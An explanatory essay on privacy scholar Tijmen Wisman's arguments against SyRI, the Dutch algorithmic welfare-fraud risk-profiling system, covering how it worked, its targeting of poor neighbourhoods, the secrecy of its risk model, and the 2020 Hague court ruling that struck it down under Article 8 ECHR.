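# Tijmen Wisman's arguments against algorithmic risk profiling of welfare recipients

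## Tijmen Wisman, SyRI and the court case

Tijmen Wisman is a Dutch privacy scholar who helped bring the lawsuit that ended SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or System Risk Indication). The Dutch government used SyRI to link records from different public bodies and search them for signs of welfare, tax and labour-law fraud. It was a form of risk profiling, the automated use of personal data to estimate who is more likely to have broken a rule. Wisman argues that such profiling treats people as suspects without cause and mainly affects the poor. He also argues that the people affected cannot check it and that it gives the state too much power over them. He does not reject all government profiling. In *The SyRI Victory* (2020), he and Hendrickx, a human rights lawyer from the case, wrote that some of it may serve legitimate purposes, depending largely on the agency's duties and the safeguards.

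Wisman is an assistant professor at the law faculty of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, where he teaches privacy, data protection and internet governance. He began his doctoral research in 2010 and defended his thesis in 2019, according to his staff page, VU Amsterdam's *mr. Tijmen Wisman*. The thesis examined how the European Commission treats the right to privacy when it introduces connected devices that European Union policy makes compulsory in homes and cars. Examples include smart electricity meters and eCall, which lets a car call the emergency services after a crash. SyRI also relied largely on data that people had little choice about handing over.

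When the court ruled in February 2020, Wisman chaired one of the claimants, the Platform Bescherming Burgerrechten (Platform for the Protection of Civil Rights), according to an Asser Institute (2020) interview with him that week. His staff page lists him as a board member of the Platform since January 2021. A speaker biography from CPDP, a yearly privacy conference in Brussels, credits him with helping to write both the legal argument and the summons. However, the claimants put those arguments forward jointly, and Ronald Huissen often spoke to the press for the Platform, so not everything the Platform or its allies argued is Wisman's own.

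### How SyRI worked

The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) gives the fullest public description of the procedure. A project began when two or more public bodies formed an alliance. Its members could include municipalities, the employee insurance agency UWV, the Social Insurance Bank, the tax administration, the immigration service and the Social Affairs and Employment Inspectorate. The alliance applied to the Minister of Social Affairs and Employment and had to state the project's aim and duration, the data each member would supply, and the risk indicators and risk model it wanted to use. A risk indicator is a piece of data taken as a sign of a certain circumstance, such as undeclared cohabitation. The risk model is the set of indicators, links and cut-off score used to decide who is flagged. A national steering group of public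 bodies, the LSI, advised the minister, who announced the start of each project in the Government Gazette.

The rules allowed 17 categories of data. Data on work, tax, housing and benefits would be expected in a check on benefit claims, but the list also included fines, debts, pensions, property, permits, student finance, civic integration duties and a person's record of complying with the law. The only health insurance data allowed was whether a person was insured. No project had to use the whole list, and each body was supposed to supply only what the project needed.

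The files went to the Inlichtingenbureau, a foundation that handles data exchange for municipalities. It linked the files and pseudonymised them by replacing names, addresses and citizen service numbers with codes and keeping a separate key. Software then compared the coded records with the risk model. If a person, company or address came out as an increased risk, the bureau used the key to restore the identity and sent the case to the ministry. It had to destroy its remaining files within four weeks.

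Staff in an analysis unit at the Inspectorate then went through the decrypted cases, removed false positives and decided which people or companies deserved investigation. For each of these, the minister issued a notice called a risk report and kept it in a register for up to two years. The bodies in the alliance could act on the report, and the police and public prosecutors could receive it on request. AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* (2020) explains that a risk report was not in itself a penalty, because the agency first had to establish whether fraud had taken place. But the law did not oblige anyone to tell the person concerned. People learned of a report if they asked to see the register or if an investigation followed. The agencies reported their findings back to the analysis unit, which could adjust the risk model accordingly.

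In court the State partly explained the scoring. Each risk indicator carried points, and improbable indicators carried more than common ones. A case produced a hit only if its total reached a predetermined cut-off. The indicators and weights remained secret, apart from a few examples. One, AlgorithmWatch reports, was low water use, which might mean that someone receiving the higher benefit for single people actually lives with a partner at another address. Another was receiving social assistance as a single person alongside a healthcare allowance for a married couple.

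Suppose such a model has a cut-off of 10 points. Low water use counts for 6, and receiving a single person's benefit together with a married couple's allowance counts for 5. A resident with only one of these indicators stays below the cut-off, and nothing happens. A resident with both scores 11, so the bureau decrypts that record and an analyst looks at it. The explanation may be undeclared cohabitation, or it may be a broken water meter and an allowance that nobody changed after a divorce.

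Points of this kind partly measure how unusual a circumstance is, and unusual circumstances do not necessarily involve fraud. The scoring therefore works only if the indicators are associated with fraud. The State said that the Inspectorate had validated the model and that the indicators had proved effective in practice, but it did not show the court the evidence.

### Precursors and legal basis

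Dutch agencies were linking data in this way long before a law on SyRI existed. In 2003 the bodies that dealt with benefit fraud, tax fraud and illegal employment signed a cooperation agreement that created the LSI and regional teams. The Waterproof project followed in 2005. In 65 municipalities it compared water companies' data on household consumption with what social assistance recipients had declared about their living situation. The Dutch data protection authority criticised the project, and Maranke Wieringa, who studies municipal algorithms at Utrecht University, told AlgorithmWatch that it was deemed illegal on privacy grounds in 2007.

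The government responded to the criticism by moving the linking of records into a closed environment, which officials themselves called the "black box". The social security investigation service combined records there and developed risk profiles for the regional teams until the project ended in 2010. From 2008 to 2014, the LSI oversaw 160 intervention projects, 22 of which used SyRI or its precursors, nearly always in selected neighbourhoods.

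The statute came last, when an Act of October 2013, in force from 1 January 2014, wrote SyRI into the law on the organisation of work and income (the SUWI Act). A decree of September 2014 supplied the details, including the list of data. The Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, objected that it could think of hardly any personal data that the list left out. According to Civic Space Watch's *NETHERLANDS*, a text by the jurists' committee that joined the Platform in court, the data protection authority also objected, saying that data must be selected carefully before they went to the minister. The rules still took effect. Hendrickx and Wisman point out that no politician in either chamber had voted against the law.

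Agencies used the new powers sparingly. The court counted five projects since 2015: one called G.A.L.O.P. II, two in Rotterdam, one in Capelle aan den IJssel and one in Haarlem. DutchNews.nl (2019) put the number of local authorities at four, and *SyRI*, Voeten's sociology thesis on the campaign, adds Eindhoven to the three towns above. According to AlgorithmWatch, only two of the five projects were completed, and the newspaper De Volkskrant found in 2019 that SyRI had not detected any new cases of fraud. However, a single project could cover every household in a district.

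### What Article 8 ECHR and the GDPR require

The claimants relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), which protects private and family life, the home and correspondence. A government may interfere with these only if the interference has a clear basis in law, serves a recognised aim such as the country's economic wellbeing, and is necessary in a democratic society, meaning that it meets a pressing social need and is proportionate to it. Dutch courts must apply the article even where an act of parliament conflicts with it, so the claimants could challenge the SyRI legislation itself without waiting for someone to be wrongly accused.

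The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, began to apply in May 2018, after the case had begun. It requires organisations to be open about what they do with people's data, to collect data for specified purposes, and to use no more than those purposes require. It also generally forbids fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person.

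The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as their economic situation, reliability or behaviour. Both sides accepted that the data linking in SyRI met this definition. They disagreed about whether a risk report was also the kind of automated decision that the GDPR forbids.

### The coalition and the course of the case

The lawsuit grew out of a collaboration between the Platform and the Public Interest Litigation Project, a programme of the Dutch jurists' committee for human rights, NJCM. As part of the early research, students in Utrecht presented a study in May 2016 that tested the SyRI rules against European data protection principles and compared them with practice in Britain, Germany and the United States. By January 2018 the two organisations had brought in the foundation Privacy First and an association of psychotherapy practices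 concerned with their patients' privacy. The National Client Council, which represents benefit recipients in consultations with the government, was also a claimant when the summons went out.

Two well-known writers, Tommy Wieringa and Maxim Februari, also joined as claimants. They were to act as ambassadors for a campaign called *Bij Voorbaat Verdacht* ("suspected from the outset"), which Privacy First's *Coalition launches lawsuit against State over risk profiling* announced for 19 January 2018 at an Amsterdam theatre. The organisers planned to use freedom of information requests, their own research and interviews with experts to start a debate about risk profiling. The court eventually declared the writers' claims inadmissible because they could not make it plausible that SyRI had processed their data, which was hard to show because people were not told when it did. The National Client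 Council also dropped out because it lacked legal personality.

The summons is dated 27 March 2018. That summer the FNV, the country's largest trade union federation, heard of the case through the campaign and one claimant's appearance on a popular talk show, and it joined the coalition in July. According to Hendrickx and Wisman, this gave the lawyers an extra round of written argument, which they devoted largely to the GDPR and its rules on automated decisions. They say it also allowed the coalition, until then made up mostly of lawyers and privacy specialists, to reach the people whom SyRI was screening.

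Many of them lived in Rotterdam. On 25 June 2018, the city announced in an official notice, *Inzet SyRI in Bloemhof en Hillesluis* (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2018), that the data of all households in the Bloemhof and Hillesluis districts would go into SyRI from that day. Between October 2018 and October 2019, a team would then check for fraud in each household where an "unexpected combination" of data appeared. FNV members and volunteers handed out flyers, put up posters and helped organise a neighbourhood meeting, while the Platform and the NJCM's lawyers shared what they knew about the system.

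In July 2019 the city council debated the project. A majority was willing to let it continue, but Mayor Ahmed Aboutaleb stopped it because he seriously doubted that it was lawful, as FNV and Platform Burgerrechten (2021) later reminded the council in a letter. Hendrickx and Wisman count this as the first victory and credit the local campaign. Both explanations can be true, since the mayor's objection was legal and the campaign had brought the matter to his attention.

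Philip Alston, the United Nations Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, learned of the case in February 2019 at a strategy meeting of the Digital Freedom Fund, which helped pay for the litigation. In September he sent the court a letter that was highly critical of SyRI. The hearing took place on 29 October 2019. The coalition mainly wanted the court to strip the SyRI legislation of its binding effect, but it also wanted the State to disclose the risk models from two projects and destroy all the data it had collected.

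On 5 February 2020 the court ruled that the provisions on SyRI had no binding effect because they violated Article 8 ECHR, and it dismissed the remaining claims. The State had until 5 May to appeal, but on 23 April Tamara van Ark, the State Secretary for Social Affairs and Employment, announced that it would not. She intended to keep exploring the use of risk models in social security. A month later the claimants wrote to the cabinet again, as De maatschappelijke coalitie tegen SyRI (2020), this time about the WGS, a broader data-sharing bill.

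## Suspicion without cause and the focus on poor neighbourhoods

Welfare investigators used to start with a clue about a particular person, such as a tip. A SyRI project started with a district, and its software went through the residents' records to identify households to investigate. Wisman's first argument is that investigators should have a reason to suspect someone before they search that person's data. In his interview with the Asser Institute, he said that the European Court of Human Rights does not, in principle, let states process data on people with no link to an offence, and that the exceptions typically concern intelligence agencies and national security. He called SyRI a "dragnet-system". Some years later, when journalists found similar neighbourhood projects still running, he repeated the point in Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction*, saying the main objection had been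 that data linking exposed "unsuspecting citizens" to opaque surveillance on a massive scale.

The campaign's name, "suspected from the outset", expresses the same idea, but the phrase is not Wisman's. Ronald Huissen, not Wisman, told DutchNews.nl on the Platform's behalf that SyRI was "making ordinary people suspects without reason".

The legal reasoning is clearest in *Advies conceptwetsvoorstel Gegevensverwerking door Samenwerkingsverbanden* (2018), a letter to two ministers that Wisman signed on behalf of Platform Bescherming Burgerrechten. The letter is about the draft WGS, not SyRI. The Platform argued that Article 8 ECHR makes respect for private life the rule and interference the exception, and that under the existing system an exception needs a reason connected with the person concerned. It said the bill would remove that connection and make interference the rule inside a data-sharing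 alliance. The Platform also wrote that a citizen must be able to ask "Why me?" Most people in Bloemhof and Hillesluis were subject to SyRI only because they lived there.

The letter also draws on a 2017 ruling by the Central Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for social security disputes. The tribunal held that a general clause in the welfare law did not allow benefit investigators to observe a claimant systematically with a technical device. It looked instead to the safeguards in criminal procedure, where a prosecutor's order must identify the suspect, the offence and the facts behind the suspicion. The Platform thought that linked data could give a far more intrusive picture than such observation. If so, it is odd not to require a named suspect for linking data as well.

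The Hague District Court did not go as far as Wisman. The claimants had relied mainly on European judgments about intercepted communications, and the court held that these could not simply be applied to SyRI. It also held that public bodies do not automatically violate Article 8 by using risk profiles in their supervisory work. The State could point to Dutch judgments that accept data linking as a way of choosing whom to inspect, but the court distinguished those cases because they involved limited data and objectively justified profiles. The lack of an individual reason for suspicion was therefore not enough to make SyRI unlawful. The court ruled against the system because of the amount of data it used combined with its weak safeguards.

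### The presumption of innocence

Calling people suspects from the outset suggests that the state no longer presumes them innocent, but the legal presumption of innocence is fairly narrow. Article 6 ECHR grants it to people charged with a criminal offence, and a risk report was not a charge. An agency could not even use such a report as the sole basis for an enforcement decision. The claimants invoked Article 6, but the court decided the case on Article 8 and left the Article 6 question open.

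In the letter Wisman signed on its behalf, the Platform wrote that mass data processing puts the *onschuldpresumptie* (presumption of innocence) at stake, because the authorities rummage through the data, and therefore the lives, of innocent people. Wisman does not use the term in the Asser interview, where he speaks of the rule of law and the "individual security of citizens". He plainly shares the idea, but the explicit legal claim is the Platform's and concerns the WGS.

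In their explanatory memorandum to that bill, the ministers wrote that a list of people with an increased risk did not yet amount to formal suspicion, which required concrete facts about the person. The Platform replied that the data behind such a list already take the place of facts. It could not see how a formal suspicion differed from a data-based case that a particular person had committed a particular offence.

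This reply is not entirely convincing. Low water use may indicate undeclared cohabitation, but it does not prove it. Wisman himself stressed this point in a later response for Platform Burgerrechten on plans to profile addresses, writing that a match with a profile indicates only a correlation and that false positives are likely. If a match is such weak evidence, the ministers were right that it is not yet a formal suspicion. The two positions are consistent only if the worry is that officials will treat weak evidence as strong.

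Lucia Sommerer, a criminal law scholar, raises a similar worry in *The presumption of innocence's Janus head in data driven government* (2018). She argues that the presumption of innocence should cover risk assessments made before any trial. Her main example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use in bail decisions. It labels a defendant high-risk at an 8% likelihood of arrest for a violent crime, which means that 92 out of 100 people with the same characteristics are not arrested for one. But the judge generally sees the label without the percentage, and may refuse bail because of the label.

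Sommerer argues that wrongly rating someone as high-risk is the same kind of mistake as convicting an innocent person, because in both cases the state treats someone in a way they do not deserve. She therefore proposes a uniform standard of certainty for such ratings, which would have to be well above 8% but need not be proof beyond reasonable doubt. Setting this standard would force a public debate about how many false positives are acceptable.

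Her examples come from criminal justice, where someone can lose their liberty because of a score. A SyRI hit concerned a possible existing irregularity, not a future crime, and led at most to an investigation. Still, she would also apply the standard to individual risk assessments by law enforcement, which is fairly close to what the Inspectorate did. Applying it to SyRI would have required the minister to state what share of flagged people had broken a rule.

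Even this wider presumption would help only the people whom the system flagged. Wisman objects to the earlier search of everyone else's records, and the right to privacy seems a better legal basis for that objection. The court did hold that a risk report significantly affected the private life of flagged people even if no investigation followed, given how long it stayed on file and who could obtain it.

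### What kind of system SyRI was

The State began its defence by describing SyRI much more modestly. Its lawyers said that the system only compared existing, factual data from different agencies to find discrepancies, and that it used a simple decision tree with predetermined indicators and did not learn from data. The State Secretary for the Interior had told parliament that SyRI was emphatically not a tool for predicting whether someone could commit an offence. A hit did not by itself lead to a fine or the loss of a benefit.

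Christiaan van Veen, who helped prepare Alston's letter to the court, attended the hearing and described it in the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *Profiling the Poor in the Dutch Welfare State* (2019). According to him, the State also argued that people whom SyRI did not flag suffered no harm, because the bureau had coded their data and later destroyed them.

The State also had a good case on SyRI's purpose. Public money pays for social security, and people will support it less if they think others are cheating. The State put social security fraud at €153 million and welfare fraud at between €500 million and €1 billion, and the claimants did not contest the figures. The court accepted that fraud damages the solidarity behind social security, that the government should use new technology against it, and that there was a pressing social need for the SyRI legislation.

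The description of SyRI as a comparison of facts is less convincing. It fits the case of a person who receives both a single person's benefit and a married couple's allowance, because the two records contradict each other. Low water use does not contradict any other record. It becomes suspicious only after someone has decided what it probably means, so the system is then drawing an inference about a person. The claimants added that the agencies had not originally collected the data for enforcement, and that the combined files could form a very intimate profile. The court answered that people who were never flagged must also reasonably be able to track their personal data.

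The claimants' own description was more dramatic. They called SyRI an untargeted dragnet that relied on data mining and deep learning, a technique in which software finds patterns in large amounts of data without fixed rules. The court accepted only parts of this:

- It rejected the claim that the law allowed random data collection, because the 17 categories formed a closed list, although a very long one.
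- It could not verify the State's account of SyRI, because the State had kept the risk model and its indicators secret.
- It assumed, on the strength of what ministers had told parliament, that the government was not using deep learning or data mining at the time.
- It found that the law nevertheless left room for both, since the definition of a risk model did not exclude them and the ministry could develop new models.

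The court considered it irrelevant whether SyRI counted as "big data" and noted that the term has no clear definition. Wisman told the Asser Institute that the court had recognised the dispute and used the dragnet metaphor, but in the judgment "dragnet" is the claimants' word, and the court did not adopt it as its own finding. A dragnet can be indiscriminate about the data it takes in or the people it covers. The closed list addresses only the complaint about data and does not explain why the search included a particular household.

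### Speed cameras and human inspectors

Some critics in the press thought the objection would also apply to practices that people accept. A November 2019 opinion piece in Computable, a Dutch IT publication, pointed out that average-speed checks on motorways also treat every driver as a suspect in advance, and hardly anyone minds. It added that the bank ABN Amro had developed an algorithm to detect labour exploitation without attracting complaints.

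The comparison with speed checks shows that Wisman cannot rest his case only on the lack of an individual reason for checking people, since that objection would also rule out the cameras. They time a car between two points, and if its average speed is above the limit, the driver has broken the rule. Drivers know the limit and can do the calculation themselves. SyRI instead combined many kinds of personal data and drew conclusions from indicators that residents did not know. The *Computable* piece suggested that people may accept the cameras because the algorithm is easier to understand. Wisman therefore also needs to object to the breadth of the data and the secrecy of the model, as he does in the interview.

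Jesse Frederik, an economics journalist, raised another objection in a discussion that The Correspondent published shortly after the ruling. He recalled the CAF-11 case, in which an overzealous team of investigators wrongly cut off childcare allowance for many parents. He attributed this to human bias rather than an algorithm. Human decisions can be just as opaque, so it seemed unfair to him to hold only the software to a high standard.

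Maxim Februari, one of the two writers in the SyRI case, replied that a biased civil servant who makes one questionable decision differs from a system that even a court cannot understand. Van Veen pointed to the scale of Waterproof, the project that preceded SyRI, in which the authorities had analysed the water consumption of 63,000 people, far more than one prejudiced official could harm.

Scale also has an advantage, since a mistake in a central model is easier to correct than the habits of hundreds of inspectors. But somebody has to be able to see the mistake first, which makes Februari's answer the stronger of the two. Human and automated bias were also harder to separate than Frederik's example suggested. Lighthouse Reports notes that the false accusations in the wider childcare benefits scandal came partly from a machine learning model that illegally treated dual nationality as a risk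 characteristic.

### Why the searches took place in poor neighbourhoods

At the hearing, the judges asked how the authorities chose an area. According to Van Veen, the State's lawyer explained that a municipality would typically have a "problem neighbourhood" and would base its request on "the law, experience and logical thinking". The judges were not satisfied. They said that many people in Bloemendaal, one of the richest municipalities in the country, enjoy classical concerts, and that many people in a problem neighbourhood receive benefits, and they asked why that justified SyRI. The lawyer admitted that the authorities chose these areas because more people there were on benefits, and that they usually had no specific evidence of more benefit fraud.

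Focusing on districts with many benefit recipients has some logic. Even if recipients broke the rules equally often everywhere, a district with eight times as many of them would have about eight times as many cases. But this supports checking benefit claims wherever the claimants live. It does not explain why the Rotterdam project covered all households, or why a system also meant to find tax and labour-law fraud was never used in a rich district.

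The government had another reason for working by neighbourhood. The minister had said that earlier projects were meant to improve living conditions, and that the teams also offered care to people who avoided it. Maranke Wieringa, the Utrecht researcher, told AlgorithmWatch that SyRI was not designed for this. She found it questionable to pursue a social aim from the same repressive position as fraud detection.

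In his letter of 26 September 2019, Alston put the inequality at the centre of the case. He objected that the authorities placed whole neighbourhoods under suspicion while leaving better-off areas alone, though he did not deny that welfare fraud exists or that the state should punish it. He compared the practice to inspectors "knocking on every door in a certain area" and going through each resident's records. Wisman quoted the comparison with approval and added that the authorities were looking for "far more than fraud". The comparison is inexact, because residents notice a knock on the door and many would never have known about SyRI. On the other hand, most SyRI records stayed in coded form, while an inspector at the door sees a named person.

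Alston argued that a focus on fraud by the poor becomes discriminatory when it is highly disproportionate to the effort spent on other income groups. Estimates of tax fraud give this argument some support, though they differ widely. AlgorithmWatch puts the annual loss at €22 billion and *Computable* at €4 billion, both well above the State's figures for benefit fraud. Van Veen, writing for OpenGlobalRights, recalled that the letter also said similar systems aimed at tax fraud by people on middle and higher incomes had met fierce opposition and soon disappeared. *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights* (Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken, 2021) quotes the phrase Alston's office used to sum up his view, a "surveillance state for the poor".

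In the interview, Wisman himself talked more about fear and the lack of help than about discrimination in the legal sense. He said that SyRI had left "entire neighbourhoods feeling unsafe and exposed". A social worker had told him that budget cuts had closed a helpdesk for tax and welfare forms in the Rotterdam districts. The state had therefore stopped helping residents with the forms and then searched the forms for mistakes. This is one person's account, and Wisman offered no survey of how residents felt, but it explains why he saw the searches as more than a privacy problem.

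The coalition also argued that the targeting was self-confirming. If agencies search harder in a problem area, they find more irregularities there, and these findings worsen its reputation. This harms all the area's residents, including those without a risk report.

Suppose two areas each have 10,000 residents and 200 irregularities, a true rate of 2%. In the first area, the authorities search everyone's data and find 160 of the irregularities. In the second, they rely on ordinary checks and find 10. The recorded rates are 1.6% and 0.1%, so irregularities appear sixteen times as common in the first area, although the true rates are the same. An official who uses these figures to choose the next project will choose the first area again. If analysts also use them to adjust the risk model, they may mistake common features of life in that area for signs of fraud.

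The example shows only that recorded cases are not enough to determine whether fraud was equally common in rich and poor Dutch neighbourhoods when the authorities have searched them unevenly. Equally thorough checks on a random sample in each area would be a better test. SyRI itself may also have contributed very little to this feedback loop, since *De Volkskrant* found no new cases of fraud from it.

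The *Computable* piece defended unequal treatment when statistics support it. Dutch women between 50 and 75 are invited to breast cancer screening because most cases occur after 50, and few people would call that age discrimination. However, the screening programme is based on evidence about who becomes ill, while the State conceded that it usually had no such evidence about fraud in the areas it chose. Women can also decline screening, whereas residents could not opt out of SyRI. Appelman and colleagues cite a 2020 recommendation by the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which gave the lack of an opt-out as a reason for particular concern about algorithms in public services.

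On discrimination, the court was more cautious than either Alston or the coalition. It confirmed that the authorities had used SyRI only in "problem districts", but held that this was not in itself necessarily disproportionate or otherwise contrary to Article 8. It also found that the large amount of data and the use of risk profiles created a risk that SyRI would inadvertently make links based on bias, for instance against people with a lower socio-economic status or an immigration background.

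Without insight into the indicators, the model and the Inspectorate's method of analysis, it was impossible to check whether the safeguards sufficiently neutralised that risk. The State pointed to the analysts who removed false positives, but the court considered this insufficient because how they made the final selection was not public either. The court did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone.

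## Secret risk models, state power and human rights law

When the Asser Institute asked Wisman about the legal problems with SyRI, he said he was more concerned about the rule of law and people's security against arbitrary state interference than about privacy, which he called "not the main issue". In his view, the SyRI legislation did little to limit the agencies' power. It mentioned necessity and safeguards only in vague terms, gave the agencies wide discretion over which data to collect, and let them analyse those data with secret models. He said he knew of no comparable expansion of executive power.

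His argument starts with agencies combining separate files. A municipality knows who receives social assistance, and the tax administration knows what people earn. People gave each body their data for a particular purpose, and neither file reveals much alone. Hendrickx and Wisman write that by linking such files, the state was effectively building dossiers on citizens. The agencies then knew far more about people, who could not even find out whether their data had been used. Parliament could have corrected this imbalance, but both chambers passed the SyRI law without debate, as Maranke Wieringa recounts in *Hey SyRI, tell me about algorithmic accountability* (2023).

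Wisman also said that the use of secret models followed the reasoning of intelligence agencies. An intelligence service hides how it selects people so that they cannot evade it, and the State defended the secrecy of SyRI on the same ground. The comparison is a little unfair, since tax inspectors do not usually publish how they choose whom to audit either. But SyRI also used an unusually wide range of data, and the State withheld the model even from the judges.

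Such power also damages trust. Wisman told AlgorithmWatch that citizens no longer want to give the government information that it can use "in all possible ways against them". Someone who needs a permit or help with debts may then hesitate to give the necessary details. He had no figures on how many people had held back information, but the Hague District Court considered such a chilling effect plausible where privacy protection is insufficient or not transparent. It added that good protection supports trust in government as much as fighting fraud does.

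Agencies used SyRI less than the law allowed, starting only five projects under it. But Wisman objected to the powers the law granted, which a later government could have used much more often.

### Foreseeability

Wisman argued that SyRI failed to meet three requirements of the right to privacy: foreseeability, necessity and proportionality. Foreseeability is part of the condition in Article 8 ECHR that an interference must have a clear basis in law. People must be able to understand from the law when the state may interfere, so that they can regulate their conduct.

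Wisman argued that a law permitting large-scale automated surveillance needs to be especially precise. SyRI's purposes covered three broad policy areas, and agencies could reuse most of the 17 categories of data without further restriction. The State replied that the legislation used objective criteria and that its safeguards kept the interference to a minimum.

The Hague court saw no need to rule on foreseeability, since it found that the SyRI legislation failed the necessity test anyway. It followed the European Court of Human Rights in *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom*, a 2008 case about the retention of fingerprints and DNA profiles. That court had not decided whether the British law was clear enough, because this was closely tied to whether the interference was necessary.

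However, the court rejected one of the coalition's related arguments. It held that the purposes in Section 64 of the SUWI Act, the general provision on data sharing, were sufficiently specific in themselves, whereas Wisman had complained that they were "extremely broad".

Appelman and colleagues criticise the court for not ruling on foreseeability. They doubt that it could simply apply reasoning from surveillance cases to welfare fraud. They also think the omission gives the government's secrecy some legitimacy, because it implies that sufficient safeguards can make up for that secrecy. A ruling on foreseeability might have obliged parliament to specify which kinds of analysis the agencies could perform. The court also did not decide whether the law was too vague because it left room for deep learning.

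### Necessity and the fraud figures

Wisman discussed necessity and proportionality together, and his main objection was that SyRI processed data on people with no link to an offence. He also cited a letter in which State Secretary Van Ark had indicated that enforcement of social security law does not distinguish between intentional and unintentional breaches. SyRI could therefore lead to someone being punished for an honest mistake on a form. The coalition added that the State had not shown a need for such a severe instrument and that the projects had produced no results.

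The State responded with its uncontested fraud estimates and put the social damage from social security fraud at another €135 million. The court accepted that there was a pressing social need. It gave the State some discretion, as European case law requires, and noted that fraud also harms confidence in the economic system. The court said that the State did not have to prove beforehand that SyRI worked, and that the coalition had not shown that better checks at the application stage would make the system unnecessary.

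The State's figures describe the size of the fraud problem, not how much money SyRI could recover. *AlgorithmWatch* gives an estimate of €150 million a year for welfare fraud, and reports that municipalities, the UWV and the Social Insurance Bank detected more than €744 million in fraudulent claims between 2013 and 2018. If that period covers six full years, the average is about €124 million a year. These bodies seem to have detected this fraud without SyRI. Either they were already finding most of the fraud, or the estimate mainly reflects the cases they knew about.

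*De Volkskrant*'s finding that SyRI had detected no new fraud is the only figure that measures the system's own contribution. The project reports that Wieringa examined help explain it:

- In Eindhoven, the team largely had to work around SyRI for half of the investigation because of problems with the quality and combination of the data. It did not use the system at all for the other half.
- In Capelle aan den IJssel, SyRI produced no insights that the team had not already obtained by other methods, and nobody followed up its leads.
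- Rotterdam cancelled its first project after a month for lack of capacity, and Haarlem later stopped its project for lack of time.

These results give little support to the State's statement in court that the indicators had proved themselves in practice. They do not prove that the risk model picked the wrong people either, because a lead has to be investigated before anyone can know whether it was correct. The court's approach to necessity seems rather generous, since the need to fight fraud was well established but there was hardly any evidence that SyRI helped.

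### Proportionality and the secret model

Wisman objected on proportionality grounds to the amount of data and the secrecy of the model. The State pointed to limits in the legislation, such as the coding of personal data, retention periods, a duty of confidentiality and a separate analysis unit at the Inspectorate. The court considered these but found them insufficient. It held that a state has a special responsibility to strike the right balance when it applies new technology, partly because people find it hard to judge how such a system affects their lives.

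In 2017, well before the hearing, the ministry decided to keep the risk models secret. The coalition had submitted a freedom of information request covering 113 documents. The ministry released 12 in full and 52 in part, and withheld the other 49. Some of those were irrelevant or already public, but Wieringa notes that the ministry also withheld audit reports and privacy impact assessments, which outsiders would have needed to judge whether SyRI was proportionate.

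In 2018 members of parliament proposed publishing the algorithms or, if that was impossible, arranging a technical audit. Van Ark advised against the motion, warning that potential offenders could adapt their behaviour. The State gave the court the same reason for withholding the model. *AlgorithmWatch* objected that many of the indicators, such as low water use, were already known, and that a fraudster was unlikely to leave the tap running to avoid suspicion.

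The government had itself published several examples when it proposed the law. They included a bank balance that grew exponentially within a year, a person with several lock-up garages who registered multiple vehicles in a short time, and a social assistance recipient whose savings were known to the tax administration but not to the municipality.

Publication would help fraudsters evade some indicators more than others. Someone could easily spread vehicle registrations over a longer period. Savings that are already in the tax records are harder to hide, and the simplest way to avoid a mismatch with those records is to declare them. The State therefore had some reason to keep exact weights and cut-off scores from the public, but this does not explain why it gave the judges no verifiable information. The proposed audit would have addressed much of the concern about evasion.

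The court did not require the State to publish everything. It held that the legislation needed to provide insight into the indicators and the model, or at least further safeguards to compensate for the lack of insight. Without either, three things became difficult or impossible:

- **Defending oneself.** Flagged people could not challenge a risk report if they did not know how the model had produced it. People who were not flagged could not find out whether the agencies had processed their data on correct grounds.
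- **Checking for bias.** Nobody outside the system could tell whether its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of discrimination.
- **Judging which data were needed.** Whether a project needs data on debts, for example, depends partly on what the risk model does with them.

Hendrickx and Wisman give particular weight to the first point and call the ability to defend oneself a hallmark of the rule of law. On this point, the court came closest to Wisman's own argument that the executive must answer to someone. It found that neither the people affected nor the judges could properly check what the executive had done.

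The third point also led the court to criticize the lack of an independent review, before a project began, of how intrusive the combined files would be. Each agency had to assess whether the project needed its data, but in a project with housing, tax and benefit records, three agencies might each reasonably conclude that their contribution was modest.

The LSI, the national steering group, could not fill this gap because its advice was not binding and its members represented bodies with an interest in fighting fraud. The Inspectorate sat on the LSI, could take part in a project and made the final selection of cases. The State did not explain how it kept these roles apart. The Dutch data protection authority provided only general supervision afterwards.

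The State also argued that it did not need to carry out a data protection impact assessment (a study of the risks to the people concerned) for each project, because it had already done one for the legislation. The court was not convinced, because that assessment predated the GDPR and, with only five projects, it was unclear why the State could not assess each one separately. The court ruled that the SyRI legislation did not strike a fair balance because of the combination of secrecy, the large amount of data and the lack of an independent prior review.

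### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The coalition, with strong support from the FNV, also relied on Article 22 GDPR, the ban on fully automated decisions. It argued that a risk report was such a decision. Analysts looked at the cases, but in the coalition's view they mainly removed false positives, which did not count as meaningful human intervention. The State denied that SyRI made automated decisions and argued that, even if it did, the system met the conditions for an exception.

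The court held that SyRI was not aimed at producing legal effects, but that a risk report had a similarly significant effect on a person's private life. It declined to decide whether the process was fully automated or whether an exception applied, and used the report's effect only to assess how serious the interference was under Article 8 ECHR.

A ruling on Article 22 might not have helped the coalition. Appelman and colleagues explain that national law may authorise automated decisions if it includes suitable safeguards, and that the GDPR's preamble expressly mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion. The safeguards they list include human intervention and a chance to contest the decision. SyRI would have had difficulty providing a chance to contest, since people did not automatically learn that a risk report existed.

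### What the coalition did not win

Hendrickx and Wisman called the outcome a "landslide victory". The coalition did achieve its main aim, and the court ordered the State to pay its costs. Formally, the SyRI provisions lost their binding effect only for the four remaining claimants and the people whose interests they represented. But one of the four, Privacy First, acts for everyone in the Netherlands. Before the ruling, Wisman had hoped that the court would find SyRI incompatible with both the right to privacy and the GDPR. He got the first of these, but several of the coalition's other claims failed or remained undecided:

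- Besides Article 6 ECHR, the court left open whether SyRI breached Article 13 ECHR, which guarantees an effective remedy, or specific articles of the GDPR.
- It refused to order disclosure of the risk models from G.A.L.O.P. II and Capelle. The claimants could seek disclosure through the administrative courts, and the State did not have to hand over the models just because the SyRI legislation was unlawful.
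- It refused to order the destruction of all SyRI data, since it found the claim too general and too dependent on individual circumstances.
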